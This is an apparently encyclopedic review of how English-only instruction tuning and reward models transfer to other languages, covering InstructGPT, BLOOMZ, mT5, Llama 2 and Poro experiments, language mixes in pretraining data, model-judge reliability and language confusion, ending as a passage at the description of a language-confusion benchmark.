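# Cross-lingual transfer of English-only instruction tuning and reward models

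## Training in one language, and what InstructGPT did in others

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a language model shows in one language behaviour it learned from text in another. It matters most for the behaviours that turn a text predictor into an assistant, such as following instructions, giving answers people prefer and declining some requests. Developers have often taught these behaviours with examples and judgements almost entirely in English, yet the resulting assistants also show them, to varying degrees, when given requests in French, Korean or Swahili. OpenAI reported an early case in 2022, when it introduced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions.

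### From text predictor to assistant

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, usually one that mixes many languages. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a request for a story about a frog, it may write the story, or it may instead write more requests like it, because the web also contains lists of writing exercises.

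In the next step, instruction tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the base model to reproduce the responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, and the rest came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface.

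Preference training uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which is higher for responses the contractors would probably rank higher. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the instruction-tuned model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the instruction-tuned model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept it close to its original version, because a model trained only to maximise the score can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. Some other methods train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

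These later stages take far less computation than the first. Training the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), took 60 petaflop/s-days, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. Even so, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time on test prompts from the same mostly English source.

### How much of the text is English

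The training text for GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT, was 93% English and 7% other languages by word count, according to the paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). For the previous model, GPT-2, OpenAI had tried to filter out everything but English. About 10 megabytes of French remained, and GPT-2 could still translate a little between French and English. OpenAI did not apply such a filter to GPT-3's corpus, which *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021) describes as a deliberate choice. *Beyond English* (2025) puts French at 1.82% of the corpus, German at 1.47%, Swedish at 0.11% and Thai at 0.01%. That is about 3.6 billion tokens of French (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 221 million of Swedish.

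Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is the other standard example, mainly because Meta published its language mix. According to *MEXA* (2024), Meta ran an automatic language identifier over the corpus, accepted labels with confidence above 0.5, and listed the 27 languages that each made up more than 0.005% of the text. English makes up 89.70%. The next largest entry, at 8.38%, is "unknown", which is partly programming code. The shares then drop to 0.17% for German and 0.16% for French, as *Getting More from Less* (2024) reports.

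Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, so even German's 0.17% share amounts to 3.4 billion tokens. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) uses such counts to classify languages by how much of each was in the training data. German, French, Swedish, Chinese, Spanish, Russian and Italian, at 2.2 to 3.4 billion tokens each, count as high-resource. Korean, Finnish, Bulgarian and others fall in a middle band that goes down to 0.2 billion. Greek, Hindi and Icelandic count as low-resource because they are missing from Meta's list and probably occur only in traces. Hindi is in the same class as Icelandic because the classification reflects the amount of training data, not how widely a language is used.

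Models pretrained on a language mix like GPT-3's or Llama 2's are called English-centric. Newer models are still more English-centric than their multilingual reputation suggests. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated the pretraining mix of several open models by having each generate 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each text. The method assumes that the languages a model generates unprompted reflect its pretraining data. For Llama 2, whose actual mix is public, the estimated and actual rankings of languages correlated at 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes (1 would be a perfect match). This is good support for the estimated order of the languages and weaker support for the exact percentages.

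| Corpus or model | English | German | French | Chinese | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a large public crawl of the web) | 43.0% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 4.1% | sample, Takase and Honda |
| GPT-3 | 92.6% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.1% | count, *Beyond English* |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | Meta's figures |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 2.6% | estimate, Takase and Honda |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 22.8% | estimate, Takase and Honda |
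| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.1% | estimate, Takase and Honda |

Few developers publish the language mix of their training data, so researchers have to rely on estimates. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 open model releases up to August 2026 and found that two met the standard for disclosing language composition. Llama 2 was one of them, but its successor Llama 3.1 fell short. For most models, anyone relating a model's behaviour in Finnish to the amount of Finnish in its training data therefore has to guess that amount.

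By the time instruction tuning begins, a model has learned a good deal of French, some Swedish and a trace of Icelandic, but from then on it sees almost nothing but English. It isn't obvious how it should then respond to a French request, because English requests with English answers fit at least three different lessons: answer requests, answer only requests in English, or answer every request in English. Only a test in another language can show which one the model learned.

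### The frog in ancient Greece

OpenAI ran that test informally with InstructGPT. The paper's main text describes the tuning data as "over 96% English". According to the appendix, Ouyang and colleagues ran a lightweight language classifier over all of the roughly 110,000 prompts in their datasets, and it labelled about 96% of them English. They estimate that the true share may be 99% or higher, because the classifier makes mistakes. That leaves about 4,400 prompts in other languages by the classifier's count, or about 1,100 or fewer by their estimate. The appendix lists 36 other languages, including Spanish, French, German, Malayalam, Esperanto and Tibetan. If the estimate is right, most of the non-English labels were errors, and some of the listed languages may never have been in the data.

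French and Swedish are both listed among the languages in InstructGPT's prompt data, which affects whether its results in those languages count as zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024) defines the term strictly, as tuning a model on data in one language only and then prompting it in another. InstructGPT had probably seen a few French instructions, but nobody has reported how many or what the responses to them looked like.

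The main example is a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued the request with three more writing exercises in French, about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Its frog, lost and exhausted, jumps into a time machine, wanders the steep streets of an ancient city, and eventually gets to Greece.

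Given the same request in Swedish, GPT-3 again responded in the language of the prompt and again failed to write the story. It produced a series of exercises and questions, such as whether the reader regrets anything in life. InstructGPT wrote a complete story about a frog in ancient Greece, but this time in English, apart from two uses of the Swedish word for frog, *groda*, in the middle of English sentences.

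Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but they did not select among the outputs. The outputs may differ because GPT-3's training corpus held about 16 times as much French as Swedish. They may also differ because the French prompt ends with "en français", which explicitly asks for French, while the Swedish prompt names no language. With only one printed sample for each prompt, the difference could even be due to chance.

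The authors acknowledge that they "do not track these behaviors quantitatively" and that the model often produced English even when the instruction was in another language. The paper does not record how often this happened, in which languages, or for which kinds of request. The authors add that GPT-3 could also do such tasks with more careful prompting, so the tuning made existing abilities, such as writing French, easier to use.

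A footnote gives another reason for doubt, this time about the raters. OpenAI told its contractors, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. Sometimes, however, they used a translation service to rate simple instructions in languages they did not speak. A rater reading a machine translation can tell whether a reply contains a story about a frog, but it is much harder to judge the quality of the French, because translation can make an awkward sentence smoother or a smooth one awkward. Any non-English preference data therefore carried little information about style.

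The paper reports one set of figures involving French, though they measure translation into English rather than following French instructions. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, without examples in the prompt, scored 38.9 BLEU on a standard French-to-English test. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better. Instruction tuning lowered the score to 36.9, and reinforcement learning against the reward model lowered it to 24.2. When OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, the score recovered to 34.3, and it named this mixed version InstructGPT. A fall in BLEU can reflect a change of style as well as a loss of skill. Still, it suggests that mostly English preference training can carry a habit into other languages while weakening something the base model could do with them.

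Ouyang and colleagues considered this observation important because they consider it prohibitively expensive to supervise a model on every task it will perform. If training on tasks that people check teaches a model a general notion of following instructions, and this carries over to tasks nobody checked, then a limited amount of supervision can cover many more tasks. The researchers saw the same pattern with questions about computer code, which also made up a small part of the tuning data. They also describe learning from human feedback as a building block in proposals for aligning systems that surpass people, whose output is hard to check directly.

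Languages are a convenient test of this hope because the contractors rarely looked at French replies, but any French speaker can assess them afterwards. They are also an easy test, because writing a story is the same task in French as in English, whereas a task beyond human ability may have no English counterpart that anyone can supervise. The paper calls for more research on how such generalisation changes as models become more capable, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leads, later remarked that the cause of the transfer was unknown. OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests, so the frog stories are evidence only about helpfulness, not about whether refusals would transfer across languages as readily.

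### Task, language and quality

"It works in French" can mean that the model does the requested task, that it replies in the language of the request, or that its answer is as good as the one it would have given to the same request in English. In both frog examples, GPT-3 replied in the language of the request but didn't do the task. InstructGPT did the task both times, but replied in the language of the request only once. It is unclear whether its French story is as good as an English one would have been. The frog visits the Roman Forum on her way to Greece, which may be a mistake or whimsy, and the paper includes no English story from the same prompt for comparison.

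Later experiments confirm that these properties are separable. *Getting More from Less* has models answer in English by default, whatever the language of the question, to test only understanding and problem-solving, because its experiments showed that having to write in the target language was a separate difficulty. In *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of instruction following, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored nearly twice as high when it received the question and instructions in English and had only to reply in Kyrgyz as it did when everything was in Kyrgyz. The switch made hardly any difference for French and Italian. Much of the Kyrgyz failure therefore seems to come from reading the request rather than writing the reply.

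Of the three properties, the language of the reply is the easiest to measure. A language identifier, a small program that assigns a text to a language, labels every reply. Reply-language agreement is then the share of replies in the language of the request. Such programs need little compute and are mostly accurate, but an error of a few per cent can distort the result when the quantity of interest is itself only a few per cent, as InstructGPT's own data shows. A single label also fits badly when a reply mixes languages, as the *groda* story does.

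More seriously, text can look like a given language without making sense. When Kew and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on conversations in several languages, its replies in their low-resource languages passed the language identifier's check and seemed convincing at first, but the researchers read them and found that they were mostly nonsense.

Task and quality have to be judged, and human ratings are the reference point. Raters either grade each reply or compare two replies, which gives a win rate, the share of comparisons in which they prefer one model's reply. Raters disagree even in good conditions. OpenAI's contractors, who worked almost entirely in English, agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. A study of twelve languages needs qualified raters in all twelve, and its grades are comparable across languages only if a 5 from the Finnish raters means the same as a 5 from the Hebrew ones.

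To compare languages, researchers usually build parallel test sets. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024) machine-translated a set of English instructions into 11 other languages, including Spanish, Estonian and Swahili, so that every language had the same requests. The paper acknowledges that translated text differs from what people write in their own language. Swahili speakers would probably also ask about different things.

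When a task has one correct answer, replies can be scored without a judge. Takase and Honda ran several finished models on a set of school mathematics problems that exists in eleven languages. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 solved 96.0% in English, 84.4% in Swahili and 75.6% in Japanese; the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 78.8% in English and 53.2% in Japanese. The tuning data of these models may well include many languages, so the figures show a gap but not its cause. Gemma 3 did worse in Japanese than in Swahili, which has far less text on the web, and this suggests that exposure to a language does not fully explain such gaps. Open-ended questions have no answer key, and a reply can be fluent, on task and in the right language but still get its facts wrong. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* identifies low factuality as the main problem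 outside English.

Most recent studies of open-ended answers therefore use a second language model as a judge, which receives the request and the reply and gives a grade. Kew and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 300 English prompts into each target language and then grade the replies for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Earlier researchers had noticed that this judge sometimes ignored the language of the reply and gave good marks to an English answer to a German question. Kew and colleagues therefore set the score to 1, the lowest grade, whenever the language identifier found a mismatch. This is sensible for a chatbot, since a user who writes in German generally wants a German reply, but it combines language and quality in one score. A model that gives excellent answers in English to German questions can get the same average as one that gives useless answers in German, though the two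 need different remedies. For another task, sentence simplification, they multiplied the quality score by the rate of reply-language agreement, so a model that gave half its replies in the wrong language lost half its score.

It is harder to know how far to trust the judge outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that compare model judges with people, as well as some that used a judge without such a comparison. In one study, of legal case summaries, the judge's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with human ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was up to 0.30 on concrete, verifiable points and 0.07 on clarity and coherence. In another, researchers measured agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.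 Agreement was 0.42 on assumptions about gender and 0.03 on quality, and it was weaker in some low-resource languages.

The low agreement is partly because people also disagree about quality, and without matching English figures it is hard to say how much of it is due to language. The judge's scores still call for caution because the judge is itself a language model. If its pretraining and tuning were mostly in English, its ability to grade an Icelandic reply depends on the same transfer that the study is meant to measure. This could bias the results in either direction. Transfer will look better than it is if the judge takes fluent-looking Icelandic at face value, and worse if it marks down text it handles poorly.

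Kew and colleagues tried to guard against this by reading a random sample of replies in English, Spanish and German themselves. They saw the same trend as in the judge's grades, with Spanish slightly below English and German slightly below Spanish. The judge's grades stayed low in the low-resource languages, so there it caught the nonsense that the language identifier had let through. Gibberish is easy to detect, but judging a correct, slightly clumsy Greek answer against a fluent, wrong one is much harder, and their manual check did not include Greek.

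## Instruction tuning on English alone

InstructGPT's tuning data may have included a few French and Swedish instructions, so the frog stories cannot show what a model learns from English alone. Later researchers tuned base models on instructions and responses only in English, then prompted them in languages absent from the tuning data. The pretraining data nearly always includes these languages, so the experiments test whether a model also needs them in instruction tuning.

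If a model tuned on English instructions does better in Russian than its base model, something has transferred. If it does worse in Russian than in English, the transfer may be incomplete, or the base model may have known less Russian to begin with. To measure what a developer loses by using English data, researchers also have to tune a copy of the base model on Russian data. Many languages have no large instruction dataset for this comparison.

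### Picking answers in other languages

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, ran an early large experiment on English-only instruction tuning. They used two families of open base models, BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters, pretrained on 46 natural languages) and mT5 (up to 13 billion parameters, pretrained on 101 languages). For the English-only runs, they tuned these models on P3, a collection of existing English datasets for tasks such as summarising and answering questions, rewritten as prompts with answers. The better-known BLOOMZ and mT0 models were tuned on a larger collection, xP3, which covers 46 languages and is only 39% English. Only the variants whose names end in "-P3" were tuned on English alone.

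The researchers excluded whole types of task from tuning and tested the model on them. In one, the model picks the more plausible ending for a story. In another, it classifies a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each of the given answers and count the most probable one as its choice, so the model does not write a reply.

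On multilingual sentence completion, BLOOMZ-P3 scored over 50% higher than BLOOM in relative terms, but BLOOM had done only about as well as random guessing. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute BLOOM's low score to the test, which gave the model no worked examples and used prompts that had not been selected to suit it. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to treat a prompt as a task. That would still be transfer, because the model learned this from English and applied it in other languages. Tuning on xP3 raised the scores further. The extra languages are one possible reason, but xP3 also contains more tasks and prompts than P3, and it improved results on English tasks too.

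The test instructions, however, were in English. For example, the model would read two Spanish sentences and an English question about them, whereas a Spanish speaker would ask the question in Spanish. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried translated instructions on BLOOMZ, which had been tuned on multilingual texts with instructions only in English. On the sentence-pair task, where guessing gives 33%, BLOOMZ had scored a little over 50%, and human translations of the instructions lowered its score by about 12 points. On one of the sentence completion tests, machine-translated instructions lowered its score by only 2.5 points. Learning to do a task thus seems partly separate from learning to read the instruction in another language.

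How well a model chooses among given answers is also poor evidence of how well it writes. Most answers in xP3 are single sentences, and the tuned models learned to write short answers too. On a document translation test, a 7.1-billion-parameter version wrote 122 characters on average, while the reference answers averaged 1,965. It scored 0 BLEU, but forcing it to write at least 768 tokens raised the score to 9.05.

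### Between Korean and English

The BLOOMZ experiment lacks a comparison with tuning in the target language. Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, testing transfer between English and Korean in both directions. They assembled KORANI, a collection of 51 Korean datasets, and worked with ten specialists to write ten instructions for each dataset by hand. They then tuned one copy of mT5 on KORANI and another on the English P3, holding back seven types of task for testing. The scores below are averages over those seven types and combine accuracy with a measure of word overlap for written answers, so only the differences between them mean much.

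| Tuning data | Instructions in the test | Korean tasks | English tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain mT5) | language of the task | 29.9 | 40.5 |
| The other language | language of the task | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| The other language | language and format of the tuning data | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| The same language | language of the task | 51.3 | 56.9 |

On Korean tasks with Korean instructions, the English-tuned model gained about three-quarters as much as the Korean-tuned model. On English tasks, the Korean-tuned model gained a little under half as much as the English-tuned one. When the researchers kept the Korean texts but gave the instructions in English, in the style used during tuning, the English-tuned model slightly outperformed the Korean-tuned model. In sentiment analysis, this change alone raised its score from 49.2 to 72.4, still just below the Korean-tuned model's 74.1.

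Much of what looked like incomplete task transfer was therefore trouble with the instruction, as with BLOOMZ. To separate the effects of language and format, Han and colleagues translated the English test instructions literally into Korean for the Korean-tuned model. This raised its average score on English tasks from 48.1 to 51.4, and matching the format as well raised it to 54.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with Kyrgyz requests in *MaXIFE* fits this pattern.

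Han and colleagues conclude that relevant tasks in the tuning data matter more than a matching language. The evidence is only suggestive, because P3 and KORANI differ in content as well as language. The Korean-tuned model, given Korean instructions, beat the English-tuned one on English sentiment analysis by 77.0 to 70.6, which they suspect is due to hate-speech data in KORANI. It did worse on English sentence completion, 55.3 to 71.6, perhaps because P3 includes a dataset that closely resembles the test. Isolating the effect of language would require the same tasks in both collections. mT5 was also pretrained on 101 languages, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a base model that has seen little besides English.

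### Open-ended replies from Llama 2

*Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, by Nadezhda Chirkova and Vassilina Nikoulina of Naver Labs Europe, fills that gap by testing Llama 2 on full replies to the kind of request a user might make. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* had attributed similar transfer partly to the multilingual text in its model's pretraining data. If an English-centric model such as Llama 2 also showed this transfer, a deliberately multilingual corpus could not be necessary for it.

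Their main model was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with all its parameters tuned on Dolly, a set of 15,000 crowdsourced English instructions with responses. They then changed one thing at a time. They tried the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and they replaced Dolly with LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully selected English examples. They also tried LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original parameters and training small matrices added alongside them. Another model they tuned was TowerBase-7B, the smaller Llama 2 further pretrained on balanced text in ten languages. For some runs, they added machine translations of Dolly into French, Portuguese and Russian.

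The tests were in English and those three other languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina took requests from existing test sets and balanced them across 25 types, such as writing an email or giving advice. Colleagues who spoke the languages corrected the translations. GPT-3.5 graded the replies to 113 requests. Native or fluent speakers at the laboratory graded the replies to 30 of them for every model, and to 85 more for the main model.

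Both kinds of grader scored replies from 0 to 2 on six criteria: helpfulness, correct language, fluency, factual accuracy, logical coherence and harmlessness. A reply that occasionally slipped into another language scored 1 for correct language. Kew and colleagues had given replies in the wrong language the lowest grade, but Chirkova and Nikoulina left them out of the other five averages, so their helpfulness score covers only replies that a user could read. The table gives the human grades, with French, Portuguese and Russian averaged as "other".

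| Base model and tuning | Helpfulness, English | Helpfulness, other | Factual accuracy, English | Factual accuracy, other | Correct language, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly (main model) | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.87 |
| Llama 2 13B, LIMA | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.83 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly with LoRA | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 1.87 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 1.87 | 1.19 | 1.90 | 1.42 | 1.71 |
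| TowerBase-7B, Dolly | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.87 | 1.31 | 1.89 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly with translations | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.79 | 1.24 | 1.96 |

The main model nearly always replied in the right language, scoring 1.87 compared with 2.00 in English. Fluency was 1.81 and logical coherence 1.86, both down from 2.00 in English. So a model pretrained and tuned overwhelmingly on English learned to answer requests in three other languages in readable prose. Harmlessness scores barely changed, but the requests were everyday ones, so they didn't test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

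The smaller Llama 2 scored slightly higher than the larger one for helpfulness in English (1.87 against 1.77) but lower in the other languages (1.19 against 1.35). The English difference may be noise, since each language had 30 requests, but a developer who chose between the two on English scores alone would have picked the model that transferred less well.

### Right language, wrong facts

Factual accuracy dropped from 1.80 in English to 1.46 in the other languages, which Chirkova and Nikoulina name as one of the main reasons for the lower helpfulness. When asked for the rules of sports popular in the United States, the main model explained them well in English but often made them up in the other languages. The network therefore contained the knowledge, but the model did not reliably use it when the request was in another language. The model also made more mistakes in calculations outside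 English, and it had trouble with rhymes and with rewriting sentences, though it could list synonyms. Some replies contained no errors but also no useful information, such as a Russian reply on how to install a window blind that advised the user to follow the instructions that came with it.

None of the changes to the model or the data closed the gap. Human graders scored TowerBase-7B higher than the plain 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for correct language and fluency, but lower for factual accuracy (1.31 against 1.42). GPT-3.5 rated TowerBase-7B the more accurate of the two, so the results don't show a clear effect of the extra pretraining on accuracy. Adding translated Dolly data raised the larger model's correct-language score to 1.96, but its helpfulness fell from 1.35 to 1.09. Teaching a model the form of an answer in Russian evidently does not improve its access to facts in Russian, and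 machine-translated training examples may introduce errors.

Human graders and GPT-3.5 both rated the main model less helpful and less accurate outside English, but the size of the gap is less certain. Each language had its own human graders, and some may have been stricter than others. They gave French the lowest helpfulness score, 1.23, although Llama 2 is about as proficient in French as in Russian, which got 1.41. GPT-3.5, which graded all the languages, scored French higher than Russian, at 1.81 against 1.68. Its grades also showed a smaller gap between English and the other languages, of 0.16 for helpfulness and 0.21 for factual accuracy, against 0.42 and 0.34 in the human grades. GPT-3.5 disagreed with people more often on non-English replies, which is a reason to trust the larger human estimate somewhat more.

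Russian stood out because the main model sometimes invented words in it, a problem that a strict or lenient grader could not easily produce. The model's human fluency grade in Russian was 1.59, against 1.90 or more in French and Portuguese. Chirkova and Nikoulina suggest the non-Latin script as a possible cause. All three languages have a good deal of text in Llama 2's corpus, and the researchers expect transfer to be harder in languages with less.

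### Learning rate, data size and LoRA

This success depended on the settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Chirkova and Nikoulina trained every configuration at three learning rates and compared the results using a language identifier, a spell-checker, and a small chat model that assessed whether the reply was relevant to the request.

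At a learning rate of 1e-6, the model was under-trained, and its replies were less often relevant in some languages. A rate of 1e-5 worked in all four languages for every fully tuned model except those trained on LIMA. At 1e-4, the models overfitted to English, the language of the tuning data. They answered in English more often or mixed it into their replies, which also lowered the share of correctly spelled words. A high rate seems to teach the model to answer specifically in English. Earlier work found that English-only tuning often led to replies in the wrong language, but Chirkova and Nikoulina found such replies rare once they chose the learning rate with other languages in mind.

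LoRA worked at a learning rate of 1e-4, the same rate that spoiled full tuning. Even at its best rate, LoRA transferred less well than full tuning. Its human-rated helpfulness outside English was 1.14, against 1.35 for full tuning, though the English scores were close, at 1.70 for LoRA and 1.77 for full tuning. In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) also got better results from full tuning than from LoRA when they tuned a model for English and Finnish.

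Like LoRA, prefix-based methods train few parameters: they leave the model's own parameters unchanged and train a short prefix instead. In *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*, Snegha A, Sen and colleagues (2025) used these methods to transfer tasks from English to more than 35 languages. They report consistent improvements across several benchmarks from training only 1.23 million parameters. Training few parameters therefore does not in itself prevent transfer, although benchmark tasks are a narrower test than open-ended replies.

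The amount of data had the largest effect on the human grades. LIMA was designed to show that 1,000 good examples are enough to make an assistant, and the model tuned on it still did well in English, scoring 1.60 for helpfulness and 1.83 for factual accuracy. Outside English, its helpfulness averaged 0.94 even with replies in the wrong language excluded, and many of the remaining replies were incoherent. In Russian, helpfulness was 0.68. Changing the learning rate did not fix the problem in the other languages.

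LIMA differs from Dolly in content as well as size, so Chirkova and Nikoulina repeated the run with a cut-down version of Dolly. The results were similar, which suggests that the number of examples explains the difference. But every run lasted 1,000 steps, so small datasets were repeated many more times than large ones. This repetition could cause the overfitting, in which case stopping earlier might save some of the transfer.

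Using GPT-3.5 as the judge would have hidden much of this failure. It gave the LIMA model 1.52 for helpfulness outside English, close to its scores for several of the better models. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute this to GPT-3.5's known bias toward long answers, because the LIMA model wrote much longer replies than the models tuned on Dolly.

A small English dataset can still work for a narrow purpose. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) tuned a multilingual Qwen model to handle hate speech and trained one version on only 1,000 English examples from each dataset to avoid overfitting to English. That version was competitive on classification tasks in other languages. However, the test prompts stayed in English, and a model needs to know much less of a language to label a text than to write in it.

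### Compound and precise instructions

Users often attach conditions to a request. To test whether models follow them, Chirkova and Nikoulina added a second instruction to suitable requests, such as to answer in a few sentences, or to explain how to serve a dish as well as how to cook it. The main model fulfilled the added instruction in 62% of English cases and 65% of non-English ones, although the paper's table labels the second figure as Russian only. The helpfulness score, which here included the added instruction, was 1.49 in English and 1.31 in the column labeled Russian.

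Most of the failures had little to do with language. The model capitalised each first letter when told to in only 7% of cases, both in English and in other languages, so it had little skill to transfer. Compliance with requests to write the answer as an HTML page fell from 57% in English to 14% in other languages, while compliance with requests to answer in another named language rose from 47% to 79%. The individual figures are rough, since some rest on as few as a dozen requests. The averages suggest that obeying a condition transferred about as well as the rest of the behaviour.

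Benchmarks of precise instruction following don't need a judge. In IFEval, the best-known one, a program checks, for instance, whether the reply contains given keywords or is in a given format. Zosa and colleagues had a commercial service translate IFEval into Finnish and used the translation to test Poro 34B, a base model pretrained on a trillion tokens, 129 billion of them Finnish. They tuned the model on 4,692 English conversations, then on the same conversations with increasing amounts of machine-translated Finnish.

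Poro followed 31.4% of the Finnish instructions when tuned on English data alone and 34.5% when all 4,399 Finnish conversations were added. Even this small difference may not be due to the Finnish data, because the score on the English version rose by a similar amount, from 36.4% to 40.0%, and a run with a fifth of the Finnish data scored 28.6% in Finnish, below the run with none. English-only tuning came close to tuning in both languages on this measure, but fewer than half of the English-tuned model's replies to Finnish prompts were in Finnish. The benchmark's checks, such as whether a reply is valid JSON, can pass replies in English, so a user would have noticed a much larger difference than the scores show.

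Poro was pretrained on far more Finnish than Llama 2 was on any language other than English, yet it replied in the language of the request less reliably than Chirkova and Nikoulina's main model. Pretraining on a large amount of text in the target language evidently does not guarantee replies in that language. Poro's smaller tuning set may be part of the reason, as with LIMA.

Other precise tests cover many more languages. *M-IFEval* (2025) tests models in French, Japanese and Spanish. It found a performance gap between English and these languages, and the ranking of models changed with the language. GPT-4o led on the English benchmark, but o1 and Claude Sonnet did better on the new one. Some of the best models failed at basic tasks such as controlling special characters. *IndicIFEval* (2026) extends the approach to 14 Indic languages, with about 800 human-checked examples for each. Some examples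 are translations, which allow a direct comparison with English, and others draw on local material. Both benchmarks measure what finished models can do, so researchers who use them to study English-only transfer must also control the tuning data, as Zosa and colleagues did.

### Newer base models, and what released assistants cannot show

Most of the clean experiments so far use base models that developers have since replaced. BLOOM and mT5 date from 2022 or earlier, and Llama 2 from 2023. Some studies since 2025 have run comparable tests on newer models, though usually with a different aim.

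The broadest of these studies, *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026), tuned nine base models from three families: the English-oriented OLMo 2, the European EuroLLM, and Qwen3, which focuses on English and Chinese. It tuned each model once on about 500,000 examples in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and once on the same source datasets in their original English form. The models tuned on the multilingual data did better in the other languages and about as well in English. Here too, the two datasets differ in more than language. To keep text from proprietary models out of the multilingual data, Baiamonte and colleagues replaced many of the original responses with new ones from open models, which could account for part of the improvement.

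*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports a similar result for a harder skill, working through a problem in long written steps in the target language. With equal computation, Qwen3-8B-Base did substantially better when tuned on reasoning examples in the target language than on English ones. The advantage was smaller for Olmo3-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. A developer who can do only one training run for a given language therefore has reason to prefer data in that language, if it exists.

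*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports many English-only tuning runs on base models pretrained mainly in English, Chinese or Japanese. Runs that improved a model's score on an English test of general knowledge also tended to improve its scores on the Chinese and Japanese versions, with strong correlations for every pair of languages. This supports transfer across a wide range of models, but it doesn't show that the gains were equally large, and a model can gain on a multiple-choice test by learning how to answer such questions. None of these newer studies repeats Chirkova and Nikoulina's human grading of open-ended replies, so they don't show whether the loss of factual accuracy is smaller in newer base models.

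Testing a finished assistant can't settle whether English-only tuning transfers to other languages, because many developers now tune on several languages. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports that the instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 covered more than 29 languages. Baiamonte and colleagues list Apertus, EuroLLM and Salamandra as open projects with multilingual tuning data, and OLMo and Nemotron as projects without it. When a model tuned on multilingual data answers well in German, it may do so because its developer trained it on German answers.

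## Replies in the wrong language, and how little non-English data corrects them

The most visible failure of English-only tuning is that a model gives a reasonable answer to a request in another language, but writes it in English. Researchers call this language confusion. InstructGPT did it with the Swedish frog prompt, and Poro, after tuning on English conversations, replied in Finnish to fewer than half of its Finnish prompts. But Chirkova and Nikoulina rarely saw wrong-language replies from Llama 2 once they had chosen a suitable learning rate. Several groups have measured how often language confusion happens and how much non-English data is needed to stop it. Their estimates of the amount needed range from none to about a tenth of the tuning set.

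### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The standard test comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at the AI company Cohere collected prompts covering 15 languages for two situations. In the monolingual one (2,600 prompts), a user writes in a language such as Korean and expects a reply in the same language. In the cross-lingual one (4,500 prompts), an English instruction asks for a reply in another language, as in "Reply in Turkish". The researchers removed prompts that called for code, lists or one-word answers, because language-identification tools are unreliable on such text.

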